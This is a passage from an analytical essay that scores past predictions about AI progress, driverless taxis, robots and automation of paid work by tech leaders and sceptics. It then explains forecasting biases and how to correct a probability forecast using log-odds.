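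OpenAI's next target was a research assistant, and in an October 2025 livestream Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have one at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI declared that it had met the first goal that September (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). By its definition, an intern handles clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. METR found that the best models complete tasks lasting about a working week, which suggests that OpenAI's claim was fair. But OpenAI chose the goal and, as Fortune (2026) noted in September, judged success by its own metrics, so this prediction was easier to get right than one about the whole industry. The 2028 goal is harder because that system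 would have to set its own research questions.

OpenAI made the opposite error about scientific discoveries. In November 2025, it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". Ten months later, its own AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Both are significant discoveries, and they came more than a year before 2028. Altman was closer in his June 2025 essay, where he forecast that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out "novel insights".

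### Musk's date moved by a year

In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as mostly false and notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might come that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything".

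That is a good definition for scoring, because one clear exception shows that the condition has not been met. In August 2026, AI agents still couldn't beat a top player at Slay the Spire 2 or plan a wedding. In November, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Musk's prediction will almost certainly fail. Because "for sure" expresses complete certainty, it will also be his worst miss by any scoring rule.

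### Some predictions were late and others were wrong

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made one of the more precise predictions about 2026, that models would work autonomously for eight-hour days by the middle of the year. At a 50% success rate, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February. At an 80% success rate, AI probably reached eight hours around October, a few months later than he predicted. The table below adds his prediction to the statements by company leaders.

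| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Result by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Not met |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Met in programming, with little sign of it elsewhere |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Met at Anthropic eight to 12 months late |
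| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Not met at Anthropic by the deadline |
| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any person at anything, "for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI "likely" to produce novel insights | End of 2026 | Met |
| Schrittwieser, 2025 | AI works alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% success, probably late at 80% |
| Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant is "plausible" | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's definition |
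| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI capable of very small discoveries | End of 2026 | Far exceeded |

In six of these nine statements, the speaker claimed more than that something "may" happen or is "plausible". Three of those six came true, if a 50% success rate is enough for Schrittwieser's. If the speakers were 75% confident on average, they expected four or five to come true. If that confidence was justified, three or fewer would still come true about one time in six by chance, even if the statements were independent and nobody had picked them for being famous. The count is therefore very weak evidence about whether company leaders expect too much, too soon, and the individual misses are more informative.

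Amodei's 90% prediction came true within about a year of its deadline. In 2024, Aidan McLau made a bolder prediction, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so a forecast of 5% would have earned a better Brier score. But AI solved one of the problems in September 2026, about nine months after McLau's deadline. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given just a 20% chance of this happening by 2030. Planners who relied on the panel would probably have been unprepared, whereas relying on McLau would have made them ready slightly too soon.

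Musk's predictions were wrong in a more basic way, because he treated intelligence as a single quantity that would pass the human level at every task at about the same time. By late 2026 AI had proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but it could still lose a card game. It is therefore hard to say how much too early his date was, or whether the event he described will ever happen on a single date.

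Amodei judged his own record leniently. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". With that much tolerance, his missed coding prediction would count as correct. A year or two also matters a great deal for his larger claim, made in the March 2025 talk, that within two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel prizewinners in many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident. Because he gave a probability, this is one of the few statements by a leader that anyone can score properly, though not before March 2029 unless it comes true sooner.

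The coding prediction's delay can be used to correct the larger claim in two ways. If the larger claim is also eight to 12 months late, it will come true between November 2027 and March 2030. But the coding prediction took 2.3 to 3 times as long as its outer limit of six months. If the larger claim takes proportionally as long, it will come true between late 2029 and early 2037. One missed prediction can't show which calculation is better, and a correction based on OpenAI's forecast about discoveries would move the date earlier.

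### Sceptics have missed dates too

Sceptics seldom put dates on their predictions, so fewer of those predictions can be scored. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose forecasts the next section covers, is the main exception.

In 2023 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor made a sceptical prediction about a prompt that asked for 20 words, with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and two where a word appears three times in a row. She thought AI might solve that exact prompt by 2025 but would probably still fail at a similar task that people find easy. She later marked the prediction false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from models that reason step by step before answering.

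François Chollet, who designs tests of AI reasoning, suggested in 2025 that the AI bubble might burst in 2026. By early December it hadn't. He had put a question mark after the year, so his guess deserves as much leniency as Altman's "may". The writer Taylor Lunt predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. That prediction is still open, but it looks doubtful given METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress twice as fast as before.

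Greenblatt was right to doubt Amodei's claim about code, but his own forecast of time horizons was too slow. He expected them to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. The best models' time horizons had reached roughly one working week by November 2026. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach two weeks around March 2027, about ten months sooner than he expected.

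Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, did better. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct, and suggests that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, a test of reading comprehension. So a sceptic can be right that AI won't complete a list of demanding tasks by a near deadline, even in a period when other sceptics underestimate the general pace of progress.

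### Do leaders promise early or know more?

Leaders of AI companies can gain from announcing bold dates, and Anthropic has now filed to sell shares to the public. Greenblatt pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to imply both that his prediction had come true and that AI was advancing quickly. But Anthropic also has a reason to admit mistakes, because its case for being a responsible developer depends on people trusting what it says about its models. Greenblatt worried that if its forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 failed, the company would not admit it in time.

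The counterargument is that leaders see models months before the public does. Altman wrote in January 2025 that "in the next few years, everyone will see what we see". OpenAI based its forecast about discoveries on what its "research progress appears to indicate".

Neither inside knowledge nor the wish to impress investors appears to be decisive in leaders' predictions. Leaders with inside knowledge should do best on questions about their own companies over the next few months, but Amodei's prediction about code was too early even on the charitable reading, which makes it a question of that kind. OpenAI promised only very small discoveries for 2026, though major ones would have impressed investors more, and its own AI then solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

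A better explanation may be that insiders can learn from an unreleased model what the next product can do, but much less about what happens after that. Amodei also had to forecast how quickly hundreds of engineers would change the way they worked. OpenAI had to forecast the abilities of models it would not finish for many months. In both cases, insiders had only a limited advantage over an informed outsider.

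Where a leader makes a claim also matters. Greenblatt gives little weight to Amodei's unscripted remarks, even on simple questions such as how much code AI writes, but believes specific claims in Anthropic's published model reports. A prospectus is more reliable still, because investors can sue over false statements in it. That is a good reason to ignore the 2025 interviews and use the September 2026 figure to date when AI reached 90% of Anthropic's code.

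Greenblatt also thinks critics should praise leaders who make precise short-term predictions, even when the predictions fail. If critics ridicule every miss, leaders will hedge with words like "may", and nobody will be able to score their predictions.

### Memorable failures can make a fair record look terrible

The website AGIRecord lists AI predictions and explains why people consider them incorrect. Its entry for Simon and Newell covers only the chess prediction and mentions the other three as background. A list like this can't show how often predictions fail, because it isn't meant to include the ones that came true.

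Lists that include both successes and failures can also mislead, though less severely. Suppose leaders make 100 dated predictions and 50 come true. If people remember 40% of the failures but only 8% of the successes, a critic who collects the remembered predictions will find 20 failures and four successes, which suggests a hit rate of 17% instead of the true 50%.

*2025 in AI predictions* has almost the same ratio. Of its 12 predictions about 2025, one was correct, one was partly correct and ten were wrong to some degree. All of those ten except Taylor's expected too much. If half of the predictions people made were right, failures would have to be five times as likely as successes to get onto the list to produce that result. Selective memory alone seems unlikely to distort the list that much, since its compiler gathers many predictions in the year people make them, before anyone knows the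 outcome. But the compiler warns of another selection effect, that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI. Only two of the 12 predictions, Musk's and Amodei's, came from the head of a major AI company.

Leaders tend to recall the predictions they got right. In his March 2025 talk, Amodei said that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars, help people code and talk like human beings. All of that happened. But he chose which old predictions to mention after he knew how they had turned out, so these successes deserve no more weight than a critic's list of failures.

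The length of the deadline also distorts the record. Musk's prediction for 2025 could be scored on January 1, 2026. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's first deep-learning team, said in 2025 that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can do was "still decades away or longer". Nobody can confirm that forecast until the 2040s at the earliest, though it could be proved wrong at any time before then.

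## What predictions about driverless cars, robots and paid work show

Carmakers' promises about driverless cars are easier to score than Ng's forecast because most of their deadlines have passed. The promises also concern products that people could buy or ride in, so they are a good test of the popular rule that AI capability arrives sooner than people forecast and deployment arrives later.

### Most carmakers missed their dates

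In 2017, VentureBeat collected 11 carmakers' timelines for self-driving cars, and Axios' *The race to the finish for self-driving cars* (2017) listed target years for ten companies. Both use the industry's levels of automation. A Level 3 car can drive itself in some conditions but needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs nobody at the wheel, though it may work only in mapped areas or good weather.

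| Who | Promise or expectation | Date | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Drive from California to New York with nobody touching the controls | End of 2017 | No such drive |
| GM | Thousands of self-driving cars in test fleets, according to a press report | From 2018 | Far fewer, with safety drivers |
| Renault-Nissan | Cars that drive themselves in city traffic | 2020 | None on sale |
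| Volvo | A car that drives itself on highways | 2021 | None on sale |
| BMW | Level 3 cars, and possibly Level 4 or 5 | 2021 | None on sale |
| Ford | Level 4 cars without steering wheels or pedals, in commercial use | 2021 | None in service |
| Head of Fiat-Chrysler | Self-driving cars on the road, from any company | About 2021 | A driverless taxi service near Phoenix |

Ford's promise is the most striking because the company had previously been modest about its self-driving cars, according to MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*. Only the vaguest of the seven predictions came true on time, when Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless car service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

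*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's reading none has come true yet. If each executive had meant only a 20% chance and the outcomes had been independent, all 18 would fail about 2% of the time. But they all depended on the same technology, so the failures are closer to one large mistake than to 18 separate ones. Brooks also uses the list to show how strong the hype was. He doesn't count cars that get help from remote staff, which rules out every service now running.

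Forecasts that allowed more time did well. In 2017 the head of Toyota's research institute thought it very likely that several companies would have Level 4 cars in specific areas within a decade. VentureBeat expected people in major cities to be able to hail an automated ride in less than ten years. By October 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

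### Waymo grew tenfold and still fell behind its target

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025. Its whole fleet was 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to a recall described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Driverless taxis are a real service, but Waymo's latest deadline suggests that the people running it still expect too much, too soon.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would be giving a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. In December 2025, Waymo repeated in *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* that it was on a path to that number.

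The target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 didn't look rash. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* reports that weekly rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. At that rate, they would have reached a million by October. But in mid-November Waymo was still reporting "over half a million". The forecasting service FutureSearch estimates the true number at 550,000 to 700,000 and considers a million by the end of the year highly improbable.

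Much of the delay had little to do with how well the cars handle an ordinary trip. Waymo kept its cars off freeways from May until late July, and its California rides fell over the summer. They recovered to a record of about 357,000 a week in September, according to state regulator's data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, but 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove there that quarter had no passenger. In November, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered lanes closed for construction, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eleven of these lane entries in about six weeks.

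Waymo's next target dates also look ambitious. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) repeats a report that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Reaching 8,000 would require adding about 3,500 cars within six weeks of the November recall. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the plans, so Waymo would not be breaking a promise if it missed these targets.

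### Rodney Brooks expected slow progress, and sometimes still expected too much

Brooks, who has built robots for four decades, published his own dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. They cover driverless cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight, and he gave them three labels:

- "By" a year means that the event will happen by then.
- "No earlier than" a year means that it will not happen before then.
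- "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050.

At each review he marks the dates that have come due as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. In 2025 he added the label "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived well ahead of his date but are not quite what their makers promised.

Predicting "no earlier than 2028" means answering "no" when asked whether something will happen by the end of 2027. Of the 38 labelled dates in his lists on cars and AI, 28 are of this kind. Most deadline questions resolve "no", so a list like this should score well whoever writes it. His predictions, like those in the State of AI Report, don't include probabilities, so any bias in them can't be measured.

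The label also hides excessive optimism. Brooks predicted that a laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a package from a van into a house no earlier than 2025, and that companies would deploy one no earlier than 2028. If neither happens until 2045, both predictions will still be correct. Brooks says his predictions held up well but that overall he was "a little too optimistic", and he now doubts that anyone will deploy such a robot this decade. He had also hoped for more progress on robots that help elderly people in and out of bed, and on conversational agents that remember what happened last week. He predicted that some city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he thinks that prediction is at serious risk of being wrong.

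His largest error, though, was being too pessimistic. He wrote that a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off, even within a limited part of one city, would come no earlier than 2032. He concedes that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before that. He doesn't mark the prediction wrong, because remote staff help the cars and the cars don't always stop where passengers ask.

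That defence has become harder to accept. In mid-2026, Brooks relaxed his definition of driverless in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* to allow remote operators, but only for a separate prediction about 50 cities. Under the relaxed definition, the 2032 date was too late. Remote help also seems rarer than he thought. In January he wrote that cars were believed to need it every few miles, but in the California data they stopped for remote assistance about once every 200 miles, or about four times per 100 rides. The data count only stops, though, and may leave out help that staff give while a car is moving.

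In the same post he scored seven predictions before their dates had arrived. One is that driverless taxis will reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then quintuple in 2027. But Waymo had already tripled to 15 by October, so it would need to slightly more than triple again to reach 50. He will probably still be right, though by a smaller margin than he expected, and it would be fairer to wait until the prediction's date to score it.

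Brooks also predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that it would come from research already published. Language models fit that description, since the key paper dates from 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be language models. His list doesn't mention AI that writes software or proves theorems, so someone who had planned around it would have expected slow progress in robotics but been unprepared for these other advances.

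Brooks's sharpest disagreement today is about humanoid robots. He cites the head of one robot company, who expects them in 10% of American households by 2030. That is about 13 million homes, or more than 3 million new ones a year. A company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cheap, single-purpose cleaning robots into homes around the world since 2002, a little over 2 million a year. Brooks now runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has an interest in doubting humanoids, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. He predicts that the hands of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones until at least 2036.

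### What has to happen after a demonstration

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people make bad forecasts because they apply the speed of one process to another. He thinks a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while excitement about it can spread within months. Deployment at scale then takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years.

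Driverless cars fit this pattern well. In 1987 Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars on a Californian highway. A forecaster riding with him could easily have thought that the hard part was over.

The remaining problems mostly involved rare events. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked intersections. A demonstration with one car would not have revealed this problem, because one car sends only one request at a time.

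A company also needs permission from regulators, factories that can build the vehicles, people to clean and charge them, and fares that cover the cost. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. If a plan depends on five such conditions, and each independently has an 80% chance of being met on time, there is a 33% chance that all five will be. The executives who promised driverless cars for 2021 may have judged each condition reasonably and still been far too confident about the date.

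Brooks's figure of 20 years for software is harder to defend. Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), less than four years after the chatbot boom began. When a reader asked Brooks whether such cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people always mistakenly think their own time is different. His answer is more convincing for businesses, which have to reorganise their work before they gain much from new software, than for individuals, who can start using a chatbot on their phones in a minute without waiting for their employers.

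### AI can do more paid work than it has taken over

Predictions about jobs often mix capability with deployment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. His forecast was about capability, and software did match specialists at some narrow tasks within five years. But his advice only made sense if hospitals would then replace their radiologists, and ten years later hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists.

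In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The warning can't be scored as right or wrong because he said only that this "could" happen, and the five years don't end until 2030. By October 2026 nothing of that size had happened. Most forecasters had expected that, so only the boldest forecasts about jobs look premature.

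AI's ability to do paid work has meanwhile risen fast. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

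The 41.3% score measures what AI can do on realistic tasks, not its share of actual freelance work, which also depends on whether clients choose AI, trust it and pay for it. A client who used Claude for every project would get substandard work on nearly three in five, and would have to check every result to find out which. For some projects, checking takes almost as long as doing the work.

Even in programming, where companies have used AI most, it has increased coding activity much more than finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

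A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose coding takes up a share *f* of the work behind each release, AI makes coding *s* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases then increase by a factor of

1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

A rise of 180% means *s* is 2.8. If *f* is 36%, the formula gives 1.30, which matches the 30% rise in releases that the researchers measured. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to want it. The real *f* may be different, since extra coding activity is not the same as extra speed. But a forecast based on coding activity alone would have put the rise in releases at six times the actual increase.

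No prominent forecast seems to have predicted either figure, so neither is evidence that forecasters tend to err in one direction. The jump on the Remote Labor Index probably surprised many people, since a score of 2.5% could easily suggest that AI was many years from doing such work. The small rise in releases probably surprised anyone who expected more code to mean more software.

### Deployment is not always late

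The table sorts some of the clearer cases so far by whether the outcome came earlier or later, or was higher or lower, than forecast.

| | Sooner or more than forecast | Later or less than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Olympiad gold; a Millennium Prize Problem; the virologists' test | SWE-Bench Verified in 2025; folding laundry; a robot that brings a package into a house |
| Deployment | AI companies' revenue; AI's share of US work hours; driverless taxis, compared with Brooks's date | Driverless cars, compared with carmakers' dates; 90% of Anthropic's code; almost certainly a million weekly Waymo rides |

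The rule would put every case in the top left or the bottom right, but about half fall elsewhere. Two of the late capabilities need a robot to handle objects, and two of the early deployments spread through devices people already owned. Whether a milestone needs new physical equipment therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a capability or a deployment. Green hydrogen and carbon capture needed a great deal of new equipment and fell far short of forecasts, while the milestone for Anthropic's code needed none and was only months late.

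These are a handful of cases that people happened to write about, and several could fall in a different cell if the forecaster were different. Driverless taxis already appear in two cells. By Brooks's own account, San Francisco had something very like the service he described by 2024. The carmakers selling the technology had mostly given dates around 2021, about three years too early. Brooks, a sceptic, had said no earlier than 2032, which was at least eight years too late.

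## How to find the cause of an error and correct a forecast for it

The carmakers and Brooks misjudged the same service in opposite directions, so a single correction for all AI forecasts would have improved one set of dates and worsened the other. Correcting a forecast therefore requires working out what probably went wrong with it. Psychologists described several of the usual causes decades before anyone forecast results on AI benchmarks.

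### A plan can fail at any step

People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when their earlier projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this the planning fallacy. Their examples were scientists, writers, and engineers estimating repair times for power stations. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but people often make the same error even when they are penalized for underestimating. Kahneman and Tversky argued that planners think about the details of the current project and ignore how long similar projects took.

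People are also poor at judging how small risks add up, as Maya Bar-Hillel found in 1973. Many AI milestones, like the launch of a driverless taxi service, depend on several steps in a row. Suppose a company has to train a suitable model, the model has to complete the task, somebody has to run the official test, and the organisers have to publish the result before the deadline. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

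The odds that someone succeeds improve when several groups can succeed separately. If three companies each have an independent 41% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.59³, or 79%. Real companies use the same chips and similar methods, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 41%. This could be why forecasters have overestimated individual projects while underestimating the best score anyone would reach.

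Planners often add some extra time to allow for delays. Kahneman and Tversky thought this rarely works, because people start from the original date and don't move far enough from it. They recommended asking how long similar projects usually take. When projects look too different to compare, it can help to change the units. For example, an analyst can compare the percentages by which a driverless taxi service and a coding agent overran their schedules.

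### Vivid details and nearer deadlines

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more likely, but people often think it does. In 1982 the same two psychologists asked some students to estimate the chance that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people during 1983. They asked other students for the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average answers were 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by the earthquake, even though the first estimate should have included floods caused by earthquakes.

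Professional forecasters did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, one group put the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%. Readers of a detailed scenario like *AI 2027* can make the same mistake, so they should write down a probability for the final event before reading how it comes about.

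Forecasters also change their answers too little when the deadline changes. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, treats this as the same mistake, because in both cases people replace a hard question with an easier one. They ask whether the story is good, or which side has the better arguments, and neither answer depends on the date.

His colleague Barbara Mellers tested this with questions about whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria. Ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance within three months, and a separate group gave 41% within six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. If the risk was the same every month, 24% over six months implies 13% over three, close to the 15% superforecasters gave. For ordinary forecasters, 41% over six months implies 23% over three, 17 points below the 40% they gave. This case was unusually extreme, and ordinary forecasters adjusted somewhat for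 the length of time on other questions.

The three-month answer may have been right despite the inconsistency. If 40% was right for three months, the six-month answer should have been 64%, and the error was toward no. Insensitivity to deadlines produces an error toward yes when people choose a probability that fits "eventually" and give it for next year. A simple check is to halve the time allowed and see whether the probability falls by a reasonable amount.

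Strict resolution rules add more steps that must happen before a forecast event counts. Dillon (2021) found in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* that some forecasts missed because nobody attempted the task or submitted a result in the required form. Forecasters can allow for this by estimating the chance that a system succeeds and the chance that a success counts under the rules, then multiplying the two. If those chances are 80% and 75%, the forecast is 60%. Other surprises have nothing to do with AI capabilities or resolution rules. Bitcoin mining, for example, drove up the price of graphics chips, which put the answer to one of the numeric questions Dillon examined far outside the expected range.

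### Why test scores so often come in higher than expected

People tend to extend exponential growth as if it were a straight line. Suppose an AI system's time horizon has doubled from 5 to 10 hours in 3.6 months. Someone who expects another 5 hours every 3.6 months will forecast about 27 hours a year from now. If the time horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, it will reach about 100 hours.

Small early gains on a benchmark deserve more attention than they get, even though a score can't keep doubling because it stops at 100%. Todd dismissed a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny. In log-odds, the scale used earlier for calibration, it is as large as a rise from 50% to 67%, and five more steps of that size would take the score past 50%. Scores don't always rise by equal steps on this scale, but assuming they do is a better first guess than assuming they rise two percentage points at a time.

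Anchoring makes the problem worse. Survey organisers often print the latest score beside the question, and respondents adjust too little from it, as planners do from their original dates. An outdated figure causes a similar-looking miss, as with revenue and Cybench in the 2025 survey. The remedy is to apply the predicted growth to the correct starting figure.

Forecasters also assume that a test which is hard for people will take AI a long time. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible. These are the six they put more than ten years away:

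| Task | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 27 |

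AI reached the last item in less than three years, though the researchers had expected that to happen ten years after it could wire a house. Their order looks sensible as a ranking of how much training a person would need. Few people can prove a famous theorem, but doing so takes no physical work, and a computer can check the proof. Forecasters would do better to ask whether an AI system can practise the task millions of times and find out each time whether it succeeded.

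Developers also have a reason to train for the benchmarks whose scores they advertise, while nobody has a comparable reason to raise the number of research papers. That may explain part of the difference Prieto found in the Metaculus tournament between benchmarks, which beat forecasts, and the other categories. The difference was statistically significant, except perhaps for economic indicators. An upward correction for this cause should apply only to forecasts of the score, not to forecasts of how useful the model will be at work.

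### Changing the question can move the answer by decades

Some apparent errors come from how a survey words its questions. In the AI researcher surveys, a random half of respondents give the years by which they think an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half give the probability that it will happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the two versions are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers on every prediction question in the 2016 survey.

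In 2023, researchers asked to name a year gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years. Those asked for the probability by a given date put the 50% point 34 years away. If the chance were the same every year, the first answer would imply a 33% chance within ten years and the second an 18% chance. That 15-point difference is about as large as the lean in Dillon's questions. Grace and colleagues average the two versions because nobody knows which is more accurate. A planner should at least avoid applying a correction from deadline questions to a date that came from the other wording.

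The even larger gap between automating all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116) may have several causes. Before they answered about all occupations, researchers considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues can't say which difference matters most. A gap of more than 60 years appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

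Wording matters even more for tiny probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in per cent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million.

The first survey of the institute's expert panel described three scenarios, for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Critics on an online forum pointed out that the experts had instead been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

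That percentage is the share of the panel that a respondent expects to choose "rapid", not the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a respondent thinks 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid, and 10% would choose it if it wasn't. If they answer 23%, they give rapid progress only a 17% chance. Someone who expected the panel to be unanimous and correct would give the same answer if they thought the chance was 23%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

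The institute corrected its report but defended the design. People will probably disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question would be impossible to score, but anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a good reason to ask about the votes, though also asking respondents for their own probabilities would have avoided the confusion.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The survey offered no option for less progress. The institute replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. No statistical adjustment can correct the 23% figure, because nobody knows which question each person answered. Planners would do better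 to use the panel's forecasts of measurable quantities.

### How to correct a 60% forecast

Suppose a crowd gives an AI milestone a 60% chance of happening within a year. The right correction depends on the kind of milestone, so the analyst should identify that first, then look for a set of similar questions whose forecasts have been scored. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the usual trade-off with a publisher forecasting a book's sales. Data on all books are plentiful but mix very different things, while the same author's earlier books are a closer match but may be too few. Similarly, the set of all resolved AI questions is large but mixed, and one company's past promises are relevant but very few.

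If the milestone needs a particular team to attempt something and publish it in time, Dillon's 41 questions are a reasonable match. The average forecast was 43%, and 27% of the questions resolved "yes". In log-odds these are −0.30 and −1.00, a difference of 0.7. A forecast of 60% has log-odds of 0.41, and subtracting 0.7 gives −0.29, or a corrected forecast of 43%.

A quicker way to do this is to halve the odds, which is equivalent to a shift of −0.7 in log-odds. A 60% forecast, or odds of 3 to 2, becomes 3 to 4, which is again 43%. Subtracting 16 percentage points instead would turn a 10% forecast into a negative probability.

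The table shows how the same forecast would change with other sets. The benchmark figures are invented, because Prieto's results don't come in this form.

| Scored set | Average forecast | Resolved "yes" | Shift in log-odds | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus deadline questions, 2021 | 43% | 27% | −0.7 | 43% |
| Kalshi contracts in the forties about one company or person | About 45% | 37% | −0.3 | 52% |
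| Benchmark questions that forecasters underestimated | 43% | 60% | +0.7 | 75% |

The choice of set changes the answer by up to 32 points, far more than any refinement of the method does. If a milestone has more than one part, such as one company releasing a model that reaches a certain score, it is better to split it. The analyst can raise the probability that any model reaches the score, lower the probability that this company releases its model in time, and then combine the two probabilities.

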